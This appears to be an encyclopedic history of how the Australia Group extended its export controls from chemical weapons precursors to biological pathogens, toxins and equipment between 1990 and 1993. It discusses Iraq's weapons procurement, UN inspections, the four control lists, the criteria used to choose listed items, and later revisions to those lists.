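# How the Australia Group came to control biological weapons materials, 1990–1993

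## What was the Australia Group before it dealt with biological weapons?

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of states that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. These controls are national rules that require a government licence to export a listed item, but do not ban its export. Australia chairs the group and runs its secretariat. Fifteen countries attended the first meeting, in Brussels in June 1985; by June 2026, according to the Australia Group (2026), it had grown to 42 countries and the European Union. The early controls covered only chemicals. Between 1990 and 1993 the members extended them to pathogens (microorganisms and viruses that cause disease), toxins (poisons made by living organisms, or synthetic copies of them) and the equipment for growing and handling both.

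### The 1984 finding and the Brussels meeting

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. In November 1983 Iran told the United Nations that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and in March 1984 the Secretary-General sent four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, to investigate. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes their six days in Iran, during which they examined about forty patients and inspected aerial bombs, some broken and some unexploded, at two sites in the war zone. Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed the fuse from one unexploded bomb so that the specialists could watch a sample being taken. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. A second liquid proved to be tabun, a nerve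 agent. The evidence for tabun was somewhat weaker because Iranian soldiers had collected the sample and the specialists never saw the bomb, but six patients from the same attack had symptoms consistent with it.

The specialists on this team concluded that someone had used chemical weapons, in the form of aerial bombs, in the areas they inspected, and that the agents were mustard gas and tabun. They did not name the user, although histories of the Australia Group usually state that they found Iraq guilty. In 1986 a later mission concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces "on many occasions", in the words of a contemporary account, *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*.

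The evidence about supply is less clear. The Australia Group's *History* says the 1984 team also found that Iraq had obtained at least some of its precursors (the ingredients of a chemical agent) through legitimate trade. The team's mandate, however, covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, which ones, and how widely. Two months later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984) still called it uncertain whether the weapons came from domestic or foreign sources. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* points instead to news reports, soon after the UN report, of chemicals from Western states and a plant that private West German firms had built in Iraq.

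According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review by the agency that audits the US government for Congress, the United States put five chemicals under control in April 1984 and added three more in September, while other Western countries began with four. McCormack records that Australia listed eight that August and made its Minister for Defence the licensing authority. The national rules differed in what they covered and how officials applied them, and buyers soon tried to exploit the gaps.

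In April 1985 Australia proposed that the countries with such controls meet to harmonise them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met at the Australian Embassy in Brussels that June and agreed that the effort was worth continuing. The Australia Group (2007) has explained that its name reflects only Australia's role in calling the meeting. American documents sometimes date the group to 1984, when the national controls began, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's chronology starts with June 1985.

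### An arrangement without a charter

The group has no charter or constitution, and it decides by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a decision. Its participants "do not undertake legally-binding obligations", according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. A list that members agree on takes legal effect only when each government writes it into its own licensing law, and each government then decides for itself on every application. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) still describes licensing decisions as under the sovereign control of the participating states.

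At least one member wanted something grander. NonPro Archive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807* (2023) is a summary of a British Foreign Office document about a meeting in Paris, almost certainly the one of September 1987, to judge by the chemicals under discussion. The United States tried there to give the group "political existence", and the others turned the idea down, politely but firmly. The same meeting provides a good example of consensus at work. Support was growing for adding thionyl chloride to the common list, but the members could not agree, and the chemical had to wait until December 1988. Japan, for its part, had doubts about a longer warning list, since its existing list already amounted to a prohibition on exports to Iran and Iraq. (By May 1989 Japan was controlling all 50 of the chemicals that the group had identified.)

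The members' stated ambitions were modest. Australia's government said that coordinated controls made chemical weapons harder, slower and more expensive to acquire, but it never promised that they would prevent proliferation. Even by that standard, the early results were mixed. Participants in the Paris meeting thought that controls had raised costs and slowed programmes, but acknowledged that Iraq's capability was still growing and that Iran was still buying on a large scale. GAO reported that the number of countries with confirmed chemical warfare programmes rose from about five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991. That increase gives little sign that the problem was under control, but it does not show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how many programmes there would have been without them.

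McCormack cites the British scholar Julian Perry Robinson's view that the group's restrictions had prompted new suppliers to emerge in Asia and Latin America for at least some of the listed chemicals. McCormack replies that these suppliers charged more and could not provide the same quantities.

Besides slowing other countries' weapons programmes, governments wanted to keep their own companies from contributing to them. West Germany had been embarrassed by Rabta, a Libyan chemical weapons plant that German firms had helped to build, and McCormack regards the wish to avoid a repeat as a significant reason for taking part in the Group.

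### Two tiers of chemicals

Most of these chemicals were dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and weapons uses. GAO gives the example of thiodiglycol, which is used to make photographic developing solutions, ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. Governments risked supplying a weapons plant if they ignored exports of such chemicals, but a ban would have hurt a good deal of ordinary industry.

The group sorted chemicals into two lists. The core list held the precursors that weapons programmes most commonly sought, and every member agreed to require a licence for them. Some governments also controlled the chemicals on the second list, called the warning list, while others only passed it to their chemical industries so that firms would take care over sales and report suspicious orders. In January 1989 William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that 19 Western countries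 coordinated their controls on precursors and circulated "a longer warning list" to industry (Hansard, *Chemical Weapons Control*). The group worked by consensus, so the warning list was a useful way for members to act on a chemical before all of them were ready to license it.

According to the US agency's chronology, the core list began with five chemicals in June 1985 and grew to eight in September 1987 and nine in December 1988. The members adopted a warning list of 35 chemicals in May 1986. That list had 44 chemicals in December 1988 and 50 in May 1989. GAO's account shows that the 50 included the nine core chemicals, so 41 were on the warning list alone. In December 1989 the members added a separate warning list for chemical production equipment.

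Members did not always carry out at home what they had agreed in Paris. They had agreed to require licenses for exports of the nine core chemicals to any country, but in May 1989 the United States was doing so for only six. It controlled the other three only if they were bound for Iran, Iraq, Syria or Libya, and extended the requirement to all destinations that December.

### One order, from exporter to licence

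For example, an American manufacturer in 1990 might receive an order for several tons of thiodiglycol from a foreign company that makes ink. The manufacturer would check the regulations, find that the chemical needed a licence for that destination, and apply to the Department of Commerce. GAO described what then happened to such applications.

Commerce logs the application and gives it a case number. A computer then compares the names and codes on the form with lists that officials have compiled from investigations and intelligence. If the ink company's name matches an entry, the case goes immediately to in-house investigators, and nobody can approve the licence until they have finished. Otherwise the case goes to a licensing officer, who checks the regulations and precedents. The officer can approve the application, refuse it, return it without action, or send it to other agencies for advice.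 For precursors, Commerce consulted the State Department and the intelligence agencies, although State asked to see only applications involving about 35 countries of concern. In a small number of cases, American officials abroad might visit the ink factory. Just before approval, the computer screens the application again.

Officials considered whether the stated use made sense and whether the goods were likely to stay with the buyer. Between March 1989 and about the end of February 1991, Commerce approved 294 applications for precursors, worth about $112 million, and denied none. It returned ten without action, a category that includes both incomplete forms and applications that exporters withdrew to avoid a refusal, so officials may still have stopped some sales.

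If Commerce did refuse the ink company, other governments in the group would hear of it, because the group had adopted an American proposal in May 1989 that members notify one another of denials. A member that received the same order could still approve it until the no-undercut policy of 1993.

A licence system also depends on the exporter asking for a licence. In 1988 the US Customs Service discovered that thiodiglycol was leaving the country illegally. It seized 118 tons on the way to Iran, but six earlier shipments, 635 tons in all, had already reached Iran and Iraq. GAO found that officials relied heavily on exporters to obey the rules and report possible violations, and that Customs had made virtually no spot checks of chemical containers at the docks before surprise inspections began in mid-1990.

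### The treaty on biological weapons

In the 1980s, no treaty banned the possession of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, and negotiations on a full ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), continued until 1992. Biological weapons already had a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

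Three of its articles matter for exports. In Article I, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for ...". The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Legality depends on the purpose, not the organism, so a laboratory may keep the bacterium that causes anthrax to work on a vaccine, but keeping it without a peaceful reason would put the laboratory's government in breach.

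Article III also bars parties from transferring the prohibited agents, toxins, weapons or equipment to anyone, directly or indirectly, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

Article X, by contrast, commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and gives them the right to take part in it. It also requires them to carry out the convention without hampering one another's economic and technological development. The Australia Group's members and its critics later disputed how to honour both articles at once.

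The convention set up no inspectorate or other system of verification, and it did not list organisms or equipment that needed an export licence. Each party had to work out for itself what Article III required of its culture collections, laboratories and manufacturers.

Applying the chemical system to biological materials was not straightforward either. Much of what a licensing officer can ask about the thiodiglycol order concerns quantity, such as whether an ink factory of that size needs that many tons and whether it bought the same amount last month. These questions are useful because a stock of mustard gas large enough for a war takes a great deal of precursor. Living organisms multiply, so a buyer may need only one successful purchase, and a sample in a vial can matter as much as a large consignment. The officer can therefore learn very little from the amount on the application form.

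A buyer may not need an exporter to obtain a dangerous pathogen, because many occur in nature. Anthrax, for instance, is a disease of livestock in many parts of the world, and its spores persist in the soil. An export refusal by the United States or Australia therefore cannot block access to such an organism as effectively as it can block access to an industrial chemical that only a few countries manufacture.

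Equipment for making biological weapons has far more civilian uses than thiodiglycol does. Companies grow microorganisms in fermenters to make vaccines, antibiotics and food ingredients, so any country that wants a pharmaceutical industry has good reason to buy fermenters. Some of the agents are useful too. Doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms.

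The group put biological weapons on its agenda at the meeting of December 1989, as a subject for exchanging information and views on policy.

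## Why did the group take up biological weapons, and how much did the Gulf War matter?

The agenda item of December 1989 followed about twenty months of worrying reports. At the group's April 1988 meeting, participants heard that some countries of concern were expanding from chemical weapons into biological ones. Mathews (2004), in *The Development of the Australia Group Export Control Lists of Biological Pathogens*, writes that by the end of 1989 it had become clear that Iraq and several other Middle Eastern countries were trying to buy what an offensive programme would need: fermentation equipment, technology and seed cultures, the small starter samples from which a laboratory grows a microorganism. Mathews was a scientist in Australia's defence department, so this is an insider's account, written more than a decade later.

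### The guidelines of June 1990

The participants' main difficulty was telling a weapons programme from ordinary biotechnology. They discussed issuing national guidelines to companies and research institutes, circulating a warning list of dual-use equipment, and describing the signs of a suspicious order. These measures were all advisory, so an exporter who ignored them would not have broken any law.

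On 27 April 1990 William Waldegrave, the Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1990) that the government had already alerted its Australia Group partners to the possible diversion of biotechnology equipment, material and know-how to biological warfare, and was approaching potential suppliers in the United Kingdom. He added that British law had for many years required a licence to export biological materials and related equipment "adapted for use in war". Read literally, that wording would miss most of what worried the group, because a fermenter built for a vaccine factory is not adapted for war when it is exported.

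The group adopted guidelines on biological weapons at its meeting of 19–21 June 1990, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Iraq invaded Kuwait six weeks later, on 2 August, so the war cannot explain why the group first took up the subject. The Australia Group itself says it recognized the need to act in 1990 because the spread of biological weapons was a growing problem.

### What Iraq was buying, and whether anyone had licensed it

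The suspicions about Iraq were correct. The fullest official account is *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), by the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the second of two UN bodies that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq's first attempt at a biological programme, in the 1970s, went so badly that the government closed the institute responsible and jailed some of its staff for overstating their achievements. The second attempt began in 1985 with a small group at the country's main chemical weapons complex. According to the report, the group obtained bacterial strains and laboratory and pilot-scale production equipment from foreign suppliers late that year, and chose anthrax and botulinum toxin as its first candidate agents.

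Much of the buying went through civilian bodies, so a foreign company that checked its customer would have found a university or a trade ministry. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a longer history of the Iraqi programmes, the University of Baghdad ordered bacterial strains from overseas in 1985 and 1986 on behalf of Rehab Taha, the toxin specialist who ran the Iraqi group's daily work. Equipment orders went through a purchasing division of the Ministry of Trade. Under an Iraqi directive of January 1986, this division was to be "the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, the arm of the security services that took over the biological programme in 1987.

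The American Type Culture Collection, a US repository of biological samples, was one supplier of cultures. It sent three strains of anthrax to the University of Baghdad in May 1986, and another shipment to Iraq in 1988 included four more, according to Fox News' *Types of Biological Samples Given to Iraq*.

The cultures the university ordered probably left the United States legally, because a university ordering from a well-known repository looks much more like open trade than smuggling. There is some evidence that the American government allowed such sales. An article that a senator read aloud, printed in the Congressional Record (2002), said that for most of the 1980s the United States "knowingly permitted" Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission to import bacterial cultures that might be used for weapons. However, this is a journalistic judgement quoted in a political speech, and it concerns a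 different Iraqi customer. It does not show that each shipment had a licence.

Before 1991, Iraq also imported 42 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria (The Trench, *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*). Hospitals routinely use growth medium, but in much smaller quantities. The Australia Group had no common controls on biological items then, so selling growth medium to Iraq broke no agreement among the members. Each exporting country decided whether a sale needed a national licence.

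Large equipment was harder to get. In 1988 Iraq was building Al Hakam, a secret production plant in the desert, and tried to buy large fermenters abroad. UNMOVIC found that these attempts failed because the suppliers could not get export licences from their own governments. Attempts to buy certain industrial dryers failed for the same reason, and Iraq later said that part of its research had stalled as a result. For at least one of the fermenter orders, Iraq told the supplier that the equipment was for a petrochemical complex, while planning to move it to Al Hakam afterwards.

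These refusals came two years before the group adopted its guidelines, so some governments were already using national controls against biological programmes. The refusals had limited effect because Iraq found substitutes at home. In November 1988 it moved a line of fermenters, installed in 1983, from a veterinary vaccine laboratory to Al Hakam, where the line was working by February 1989. No export control could have stopped that transfer. A common policy might have made it harder for Iraq to get the cultures, which it could simply order, and equipment that one country refused to sell but another might have supplied.

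Between 1987 and 1990, Iraq paid for a growing share of the programme's purchases by cash transfer, a method it used mainly for spare parts, chemicals and smaller equipment. UNMOVIC thought this might reflect export restrictions on larger items, but it might also mean that Iraq needed more materials more quickly.

### From the invasion to the first meeting after the war

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait made its biological programme an immediate military problem for the countries sending troops to the Gulf. The December 1990 issue of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, which opens with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), includes a day-by-day chronology of officials' statements. On 18 September, CIA director William Webster said that Iraq had "a sizable stockpile" of biological weapons, though not necessarily an effective means of delivering each type. Ten days later Les Aspin, chairman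 of the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that Iraq would have a "militarily significant number" ready for the battlefield within a few months. *Time* magazine reported that American forces were receiving anthrax inoculations. In November the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that she believed Saddam Hussein had biological weapons.

Governments were also tightening their trade rules. In October Belgium, which had required licences only for the nine core chemicals, began requiring them for more chemicals on the warning list, except for exports within the European Economic Community. On 16 November President George H. W. Bush authorised trade sanctions against foreigners who knowingly and materially contributed to the spread of chemical or biological weapons. The same day he vetoed a bill that would have made sanctions mandatory, because he wanted to decide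 when to use them.

Several Australia Group members spent the second half of 1990 warning suppliers of biological materials, equipment and expertise about the risks. Australia told the December meeting that its efforts had been useful, but that it had run into "predictable difficulties" in convincing some people, notably academics, that the threat was real. The press had reported the inoculations of American troops more than two months earlier. Mathews summarises the participants' view of the outreach as "useful, but not sufficient".

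At the December meeting, the members also changed the name of their gatherings from the "Australia Group Meeting on Chemical Weapons Precursors" to the "Australia Group Informal Consultations on Preventing Association with Chemical and Biological Weapons ...". It is hard to say how much the crisis influenced the change. The members had adopted their biological guidelines before the invasion, and the old title no longer described their work, but by December they were only weeks away from a war in which many of them expected Iraq to use such weapons.

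The group's first meeting after the war set up the expert work that led to the control lists. Mathews dates it to June 1991, while the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives 21–23 May. They almost certainly mean the same meeting, because the agency lists no other between December 1990 and December 1991. It also records that technical working groups were created at the May meeting, which fits Mathews's account of a decision to convene biological weapons experts. May is the better date because the agency gives exact days and compiled its chronology in 1996, eight years before Mathews wrote.

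Mathews calls this meeting "a watershed". Coalition forces had prepared for Iraqi chemical and biological attacks, and he says that experience gave the participants a clearer view of the threat and made them more determined to make the group effective. They agreed that the experts should consider export control lists for the more relevant biological agents and production equipment, a step well beyond sending advice to companies.

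The chemical decisions of the same meeting support his reading. The core list still had only 13 chemicals in December 1990, but in May 1991 the members agreed by consensus to control 50. They could move quickly because they already had the warning list. The biological experts had no equivalent list of pathogens to promote, so they had to start by drafting one.

### What Iraq admitted, and when

Most of what is now known about Iraq's biological weapons programme emerged too late to explain the group's lists. On 18 April 1991, about a month before the group met, Iraq told the United Nations that it had no biological weapons. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had just created to find and eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, had not yet carried out a biological inspection.

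The UN Special Commission's first biological team arrived in early August at Salman Pak, a research site near Baghdad that the coalition had bombed. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission*, published in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* the following month, described the visit. Iraq had earlier said that the site tested food and drink for contamination. Its officials now told the inspectors that biological warfare work had taken place there from mid-1986 until autumn 1990, and that they had destroyed all the agents. The inspectors saw the crushed remains of a test chamber on a rubbish dump outside Baghdad. They concluded that Iraq had first decided to deny the programme, then to admit it had existed, and finally to remove any evidence of its size and progress.

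Iraq also declared that it had imported 103 vials of bacterial reference strains, used 13 and handed over the other 90 unopened. This directly confirmed the foreign supply of cultures that had worried the Australia Group in 1989. But the vials gave little indication of how far the programme had gone. The Bulletin's editors inferred from the public evidence that Iraq had curtailed it "after it had barely started", although they also saw signs of a cover-up.

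They were wrong about the scale, as were many others. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had increased production and begun to fill weapons, rather than stopping in autumn 1990. UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam in September 1991, where Iraq claimed to be planning a civilian plant. They noticed the air defences, the bunkers, the isolation and the weak economic case for the plant's supposed products. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that the plant's poor containment ruled out work with dangerous pathogens.

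The growth medium helped to expose the programme. UN monitors found 22 of the 42 tonnes unused at several sites, and inspectors pressed Iraq to account for its imports. In July 1995 Iraq finally admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. Hussein Kamel, who had directed the organisation in charge of the programme, defected the next month. Iraq then declared that it had also filled 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents, and that it had destroyed them all in 1991.

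The group had its experts start work on the lists before Iraq had admitted to any biological weapons work, and completed the package in June 1993, when Iraq had admitted only to research. Iraq's disclosures in 1995 led members to revise the lists but came too late to be a reason for creating them. When they drew up the lists, governments relied on intelligence, procurement reports and the few facts UNSCOM had established.

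That intelligence was right that the programme existed but often wrong about the details. Five of the Technical Research Centre's sites had been part of the programme, but coalition forces attacked only Salman Pak. They also bombed a factory at Abu Ghraib that a coalition spokesperson called a biological weapons plant, though UNMOVIC later found no evidence that it had been anything other than an infant formula factory. UN inspectors made the opposite mistake at Al Dawrah, where a foreign company had built a plant to make foot-and-mouth vaccine and Iraq had used it to make botulinum toxin in 1990. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 considered the plant a legitimate civilian site until Iraq told them otherwise. A licensing officer, with only an application form to go on, had little chance of detecting this kind of misuse.

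### Did the war cause the expansion?

The group began working on biological weapons before the Gulf War, mainly because of evidence that Iraq and other countries were trying to buy cultures and equipment. That evidence was the main reason for the first warnings, the agenda item and the guidelines, which all came before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The war is more likely to have caused the move from advice to licensing.

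One theory is that export control regimes change only after a shock. A government that tightens its rules alone may lose the sale to a foreign competitor, while the buyer still gets the goods. Stricter common rules would make all the governments safer, but they put off agreeing on them until some event exposes a gap in the existing rules. After a burst of activity, they neglect the subject until the next shock.

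This theory does not explain the June 1990 guidelines very well. Counting the intelligence of 1988 and 1989 as a shock would stretch the term to cover a gradual build-up of worrying reports, and it is hard to see what it would then exclude. The theory better explains what followed. Advice to companies stops a sale only if they choose to act on it, whereas a licence requirement can delay or block one. It makes sense that the members would issue advice in response to intelligence reports, and require licences only after sending soldiers to face the weapons.

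Embarrassment may have mattered too. Zanders (1995) writes in *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat* that Western countries deserved much of the blame for arming Iraq with both conventional and unconventional weapons. The war made that history much harder to ignore, particularly for governments whose companies had supplied Iraq.

There is also a good case that the group would have reached licensing without the war. Members were already discussing a warning list of biological equipment before the invasion, and they had often moved chemicals from warnings to controls. By December 1990 they had concluded that outreach was not enough. They did so during the crisis, but part of the reason was practical, since some of the people they needed to persuade did not believe them. However, the group had taken more than five years to bring its core list of chemicals to 13, which does not suggest that biological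 controls would have come quickly.

The war most likely brought forward a decision towards which the group was already moving, and made it easier for every member to accept. No one knows how many years it saved. Even after the war, the members took time to adopt controls. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records the first export controls on microorganisms and toxins in December 1991, while Mathews dates the adoption of the main agreed lists to December 1992. In the meantime, the experts had to decide what to put on the lists, and they knew much less about which pathogens Iraq and others were seeking than their colleagues had known about chemicals.

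## What was put under control, and how were the items chosen?

The experts who began work after the May 1991 meeting were scientists from national research organisations and from government departments such as defence, health and agriculture. According to Mathews, they drew up four lists. One covered toxins and human pathogens, another animal pathogens, a third plant pathogens, and the fourth dual-use equipment. The members adopted the plant list in June 1993, after adopting the other three in December 1992.

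The United States pushed for these lists while opposing a list of agents under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to GAO's *U.S. and International Efforts to Ban Biological Weapons* (1992), the United States objected that a treaty list would be a first step towards a verification system and would create a false sense of security because genetic engineering could produce agents that were not on it. The second objection also applies to an export list, but an incomplete export list can still block some purchases, whereas governments might take a gap in a treaty list as permission.

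### Why the sources give different dates

Histories date the group's biological controls to anywhere from 1990 to 1993, mostly because they count different events. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls gives 1990, the year of the guidelines to companies and research institutes. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* says the members drafted a list of chemical and biological equipment in May 1991 and adopted it that December. That list was probably almost all chemical, since the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes the May draft as a list of chemical weapons equipment and records controls on only one item of biological equipment in December.

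The agency's chronology also dates the members' agreement to control human, animal and plant pathogens to June 1992, six months before Mathews says they adopted the lists. According to GAO, the June lists were tentative, and the members adopted all except the plant list in December. GAO's account is the best evidence on this point because its staff had reviewed the group's documents and published their report within two weeks of the December meeting.

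The agency's entry for December 1991, which records export controls on microorganisms and toxins, is harder to explain. The members are very unlikely to have had final lists six months before the tentative ones, so the entry may refer to an agreement in principle. Either way, little changed for most exporters, as the United States and Germany were still the only members with comprehensive controls a year later.

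Sources that date the controls to 1993 refer to the completed package. After the meeting of 2–10 June, the Australia Group (1993) announced that participants had completed their controls on biological agents and equipment. The main addition was a list of eight plant pathogens. As recently as the previous December, according to GAO, members had a list of 15 plant pathogens and were not considering export controls on any of them.

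### The four lists

The table gives Mathews's figures for the agents and the equipment categories of December 1992.

| List | Under export control | Warning or awareness only | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens and toxins | 20 viruses, 4 rickettsiae, 13 bacteria, 10 toxins | 8 viruses, 5 bacteria, 4 toxins | December 1992 |
| Animal pathogens | 15 viruses, 1 bacterium | None | December 1992 |
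| Plant pathogens | 2 bacteria, 6 fungi | 2 bacteria, 2 fungi, 1 virus | June 1993 |
| Dual-use equipment | Complete high-containment facilities; fermenters of 300 litres or more; centrifugal separators; cross-flow filtration equipment; freeze-drying equipment; protective suits and safety cabinets for high-containment laboratories; aerosol inhalation chambers | Micro-encapsulation equipment; smaller fermenters; clean-air rooms | December 1992 |

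Rickettsiae, such as the one that causes typhus, are bacteria that can grow only inside living cells. "High containment" here means P3 and P4, the two strictest of the World Health Organization's four laboratory safety levels.

The human list includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, along with toxins such as ricin and botulinum. The animal list includes foot-and-mouth disease, African swine fever and the cattle disease rinderpest. The controlled plant pathogens attack wheat, rice, coffee, rubber, sugar cane and citrus, which are staple foods or major cash crops.

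GAO counted 18 animal pathogens in December 1992, two more than Mathews, who was writing in 2004 and may have counted from a later version of the list. FAS's *Australia Group Export Controls on Materials Used in the Manufacture of Chemical* (1995), a Federation of American Scientists web page, reproduces the lists as they stood in September 1996. The only bacterium on its animal list is numbered AB3, so the members had probably removed two others by then. GAO's figure also fits a news report from the time. *Agreement Reached on Biological Weapon Export Controls* (Odessey, 1992) reported that the United States controlled 65 agents, which is the sum of 37 human pathogens, 10 toxins and 18 animal pathogens.

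Each list of pathogens also covered genetically modified microorganisms. An exporter would otherwise have needed no licence to ship a normally harmless bacterium carrying the gene for a listed toxin, because the bacterium itself was not listed. The controls applied to any modified organism or genetic material that contained sequences coding for a listed toxin, or sequences "associated with pathogenicity" from a listed organism. A licensing officer would need scientific advice to apply the second test, because a pathogen shares many of its genes with harmless relatives.

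The group also came to control related technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. These controls probably came later than the equipment list of December 1992, although Mathews mentions them directly after it. The 1996 lists have a section on technology for chemical equipment but none for biological equipment, and the Australia Group's June 2002 statement, *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, presents control of technology for biological equipment as a new decision. The controls exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. A scientist can therefore publish a paper on a listed pathogen without an export licence, but a company that sends unpublished production plans to a foreign customer may need one.

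### How the experts chose the agents

GAO lists seven criteria for the human pathogens and toxins:

1. Someone had used the agent in warfare.
2. Someone had developed it for warfare.
3. A country suspected of seeking biological weapons had sought or acquired it.
4. It could kill or incapacitate, and had a short incubation period.
5. Someone could mass-produce it.
6. It was infectious as an aerosol, a cloud of fine airborne particles.
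7. The target population was susceptible to it.

An agent that met either of the first two criteria went on the list automatically. Others were likely to join the core list if they met most of the remaining five. For toxins, which do not infect anyone, the experts considered toxicity and effectiveness instead of incubation and infectiousness.

The criteria for animal and plant pathogens were simpler. Mathews writes that the experts looked for animal pathogens that could be mass-produced and would kill or incapacitate animals, with serious consequences for the economy or public health. A plant pathogen also had to be infectious as an aerosol, and the crop damage had to have serious social and economic consequences. As Mathews describes them, neither set of criteria required evidence that a weapons programme had ever been interested in the pathogen.

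When the group compiled its chemical list, governments generally knew which chemical weapons a country was trying to make because they knew which precursors it was trying to buy. Investigations of alleged attacks sometimes confirmed this. If a buyer switched to a different precursor, the group could add that one too. The experts had less of this information for pathogens and toxins, so they relied largely on the intrinsic risk of each agent, according to Mathews.

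GAO's criteria suggest that history mattered at least as much. Any agent from an old weapons programme went on the list, whatever its properties, while evidence that a country was currently trying to buy an agent was only one of five considerations. This was sensible because the experts knew little about current buyers, but it tied the list to the choices of earlier programmes, including those the United States and Britain had closed long before.

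Dengue virus is a good test of the criteria. Mosquitoes spread it across much of the tropics, and most people who catch it recover. Mathews reports that several scientists questioned its place on the list, saying it was "ubiquitous" and "doesn't kill anyone". He answers that at least two countries had seriously considered developing it as a weapon in the 1950s and 1960s, and that there were concerns in the early 1990s that others might have tried to do the same. He also points out that the Biological Weapons Convention bans incapacitating agents as well as lethal ones.

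Mathews's reply deals well with the complaint about lethality. The fourth criterion covered agents that incapacitate, and an army with thousands of feverish soldiers is in serious trouble even if they all survive. His historical evidence is a little weaker than the rule required, since a country can seriously consider an agent without developing it. The complaint about ubiquity is the hardest to answer, because none of the seven criteria concerns whether an export licence would keep the agent from a determined buyer.

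The experts did take ubiquity into account for two common bacteria, *Clostridium perfringens* and *Clostridium tetani*, which they put on the warning list only. A footnote describes both as ubiquitous but recommends "special caution" because past weapons programmes had acquired them. The toxins of *C. perfringens* were on the core list, however, so a supplier needed a licence to export them but not necessarily to export the bacterium.

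Aflatoxin shows the opposite problem, because it was on neither list in 1992 even though Iraq had made it. Moulds produce this poison on crops such as peanuts and maize, and people who eat contaminated food over a long period have a higher risk of liver cancer. Experts looking for fast-acting battlefield agents had little reason to include a poison best known for causing cancer years later. The members added it to the core list at the October 1995 review, by which time it was known to have been a major part of the Iraqi programme. The Australia Group (1995) said that the changes took account of "recent revelations concerning the Iraqi BW program".

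Aflatoxin clearly met the second criterion once Iraq's work was known. The rule therefore worked as written, but four years too late to affect Iraq, which said it had destroyed its weapons in 1991. The experts had judged agents by their properties and by what earlier programmes had chosen, and neither would have led them to expect Iraq to choose aflatoxin.

In the 1995 review, the experts also added three toxins to the warning list and exempted vaccines and immunotoxins (medicines that join a toxin to an antibody to kill tumour cells). They made the lists easier to use by updating several names. For example, *Pseudomonas mallei*, the bacterium that causes glanders, a disease of horses, became *Burkholderia mallei*. The American version kept the old name in parentheses, so an exporter who searched for it would be less likely to conclude that no licence was necessary.

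### Equipment, and the case of a 150-litre fermenter

According to GAO, the experts chose equipment that was suitable for developing, producing or spreading biological weapons and whose civilian use was limited enough for export controls to be effective. Evidence that a country had tried to buy an item for a weapons programme strengthened the case for controlling it. This was closer to the approach for chemicals, perhaps because governments knew more about the equipment Iraq and others were ordering than about the pathogens.

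The second criterion helps to explain why growth medium was missing. Hospitals and laboratories all over the world buy it, so a licence requirement would have covered a very large number of legitimate orders. The United States had controlled growth medium since March 1991, along with equipment for containment, for detecting biological agents and for micro-encapsulation. Of these four, only containment equipment was on the group's control list, and GAO reported that American officials planned to drop controls on the other three. The common list would therefore loosen American controls on growth medium, which later helped UN inspectors to expose Iraq's programme. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) does not include growth medium either.

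The experts used size to separate the more worrying fermenter sales from the rest. For example, an American company might have wanted to sell a 150-litre fermenter to a vaccine laboratory in a country that the United States regarded as a proliferation risk. The group has lowered the size threshold twice.

Under the Australia Group's control list in 1993, a company could have sold a fermenter smaller than 300 litres without a licence. Fermenters of that size were on the awareness list, so the government would have hoped to hear from the company if anything about the order seemed odd.

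The review of October 1995 lowered the threshold to 100 litres, but the company did not need a licence immediately, because the American government did not change its regulations until 8 August 1996. It did so through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Biological Warfare Experts Group Meeting* (1996). The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, said that it wanted to cover smaller fermenters that could be used for biological warfare. It also removed a rule under which even a fermenter above the threshold needed a licence only if it had certain sealing joints or the user could sterilise it without opening it.

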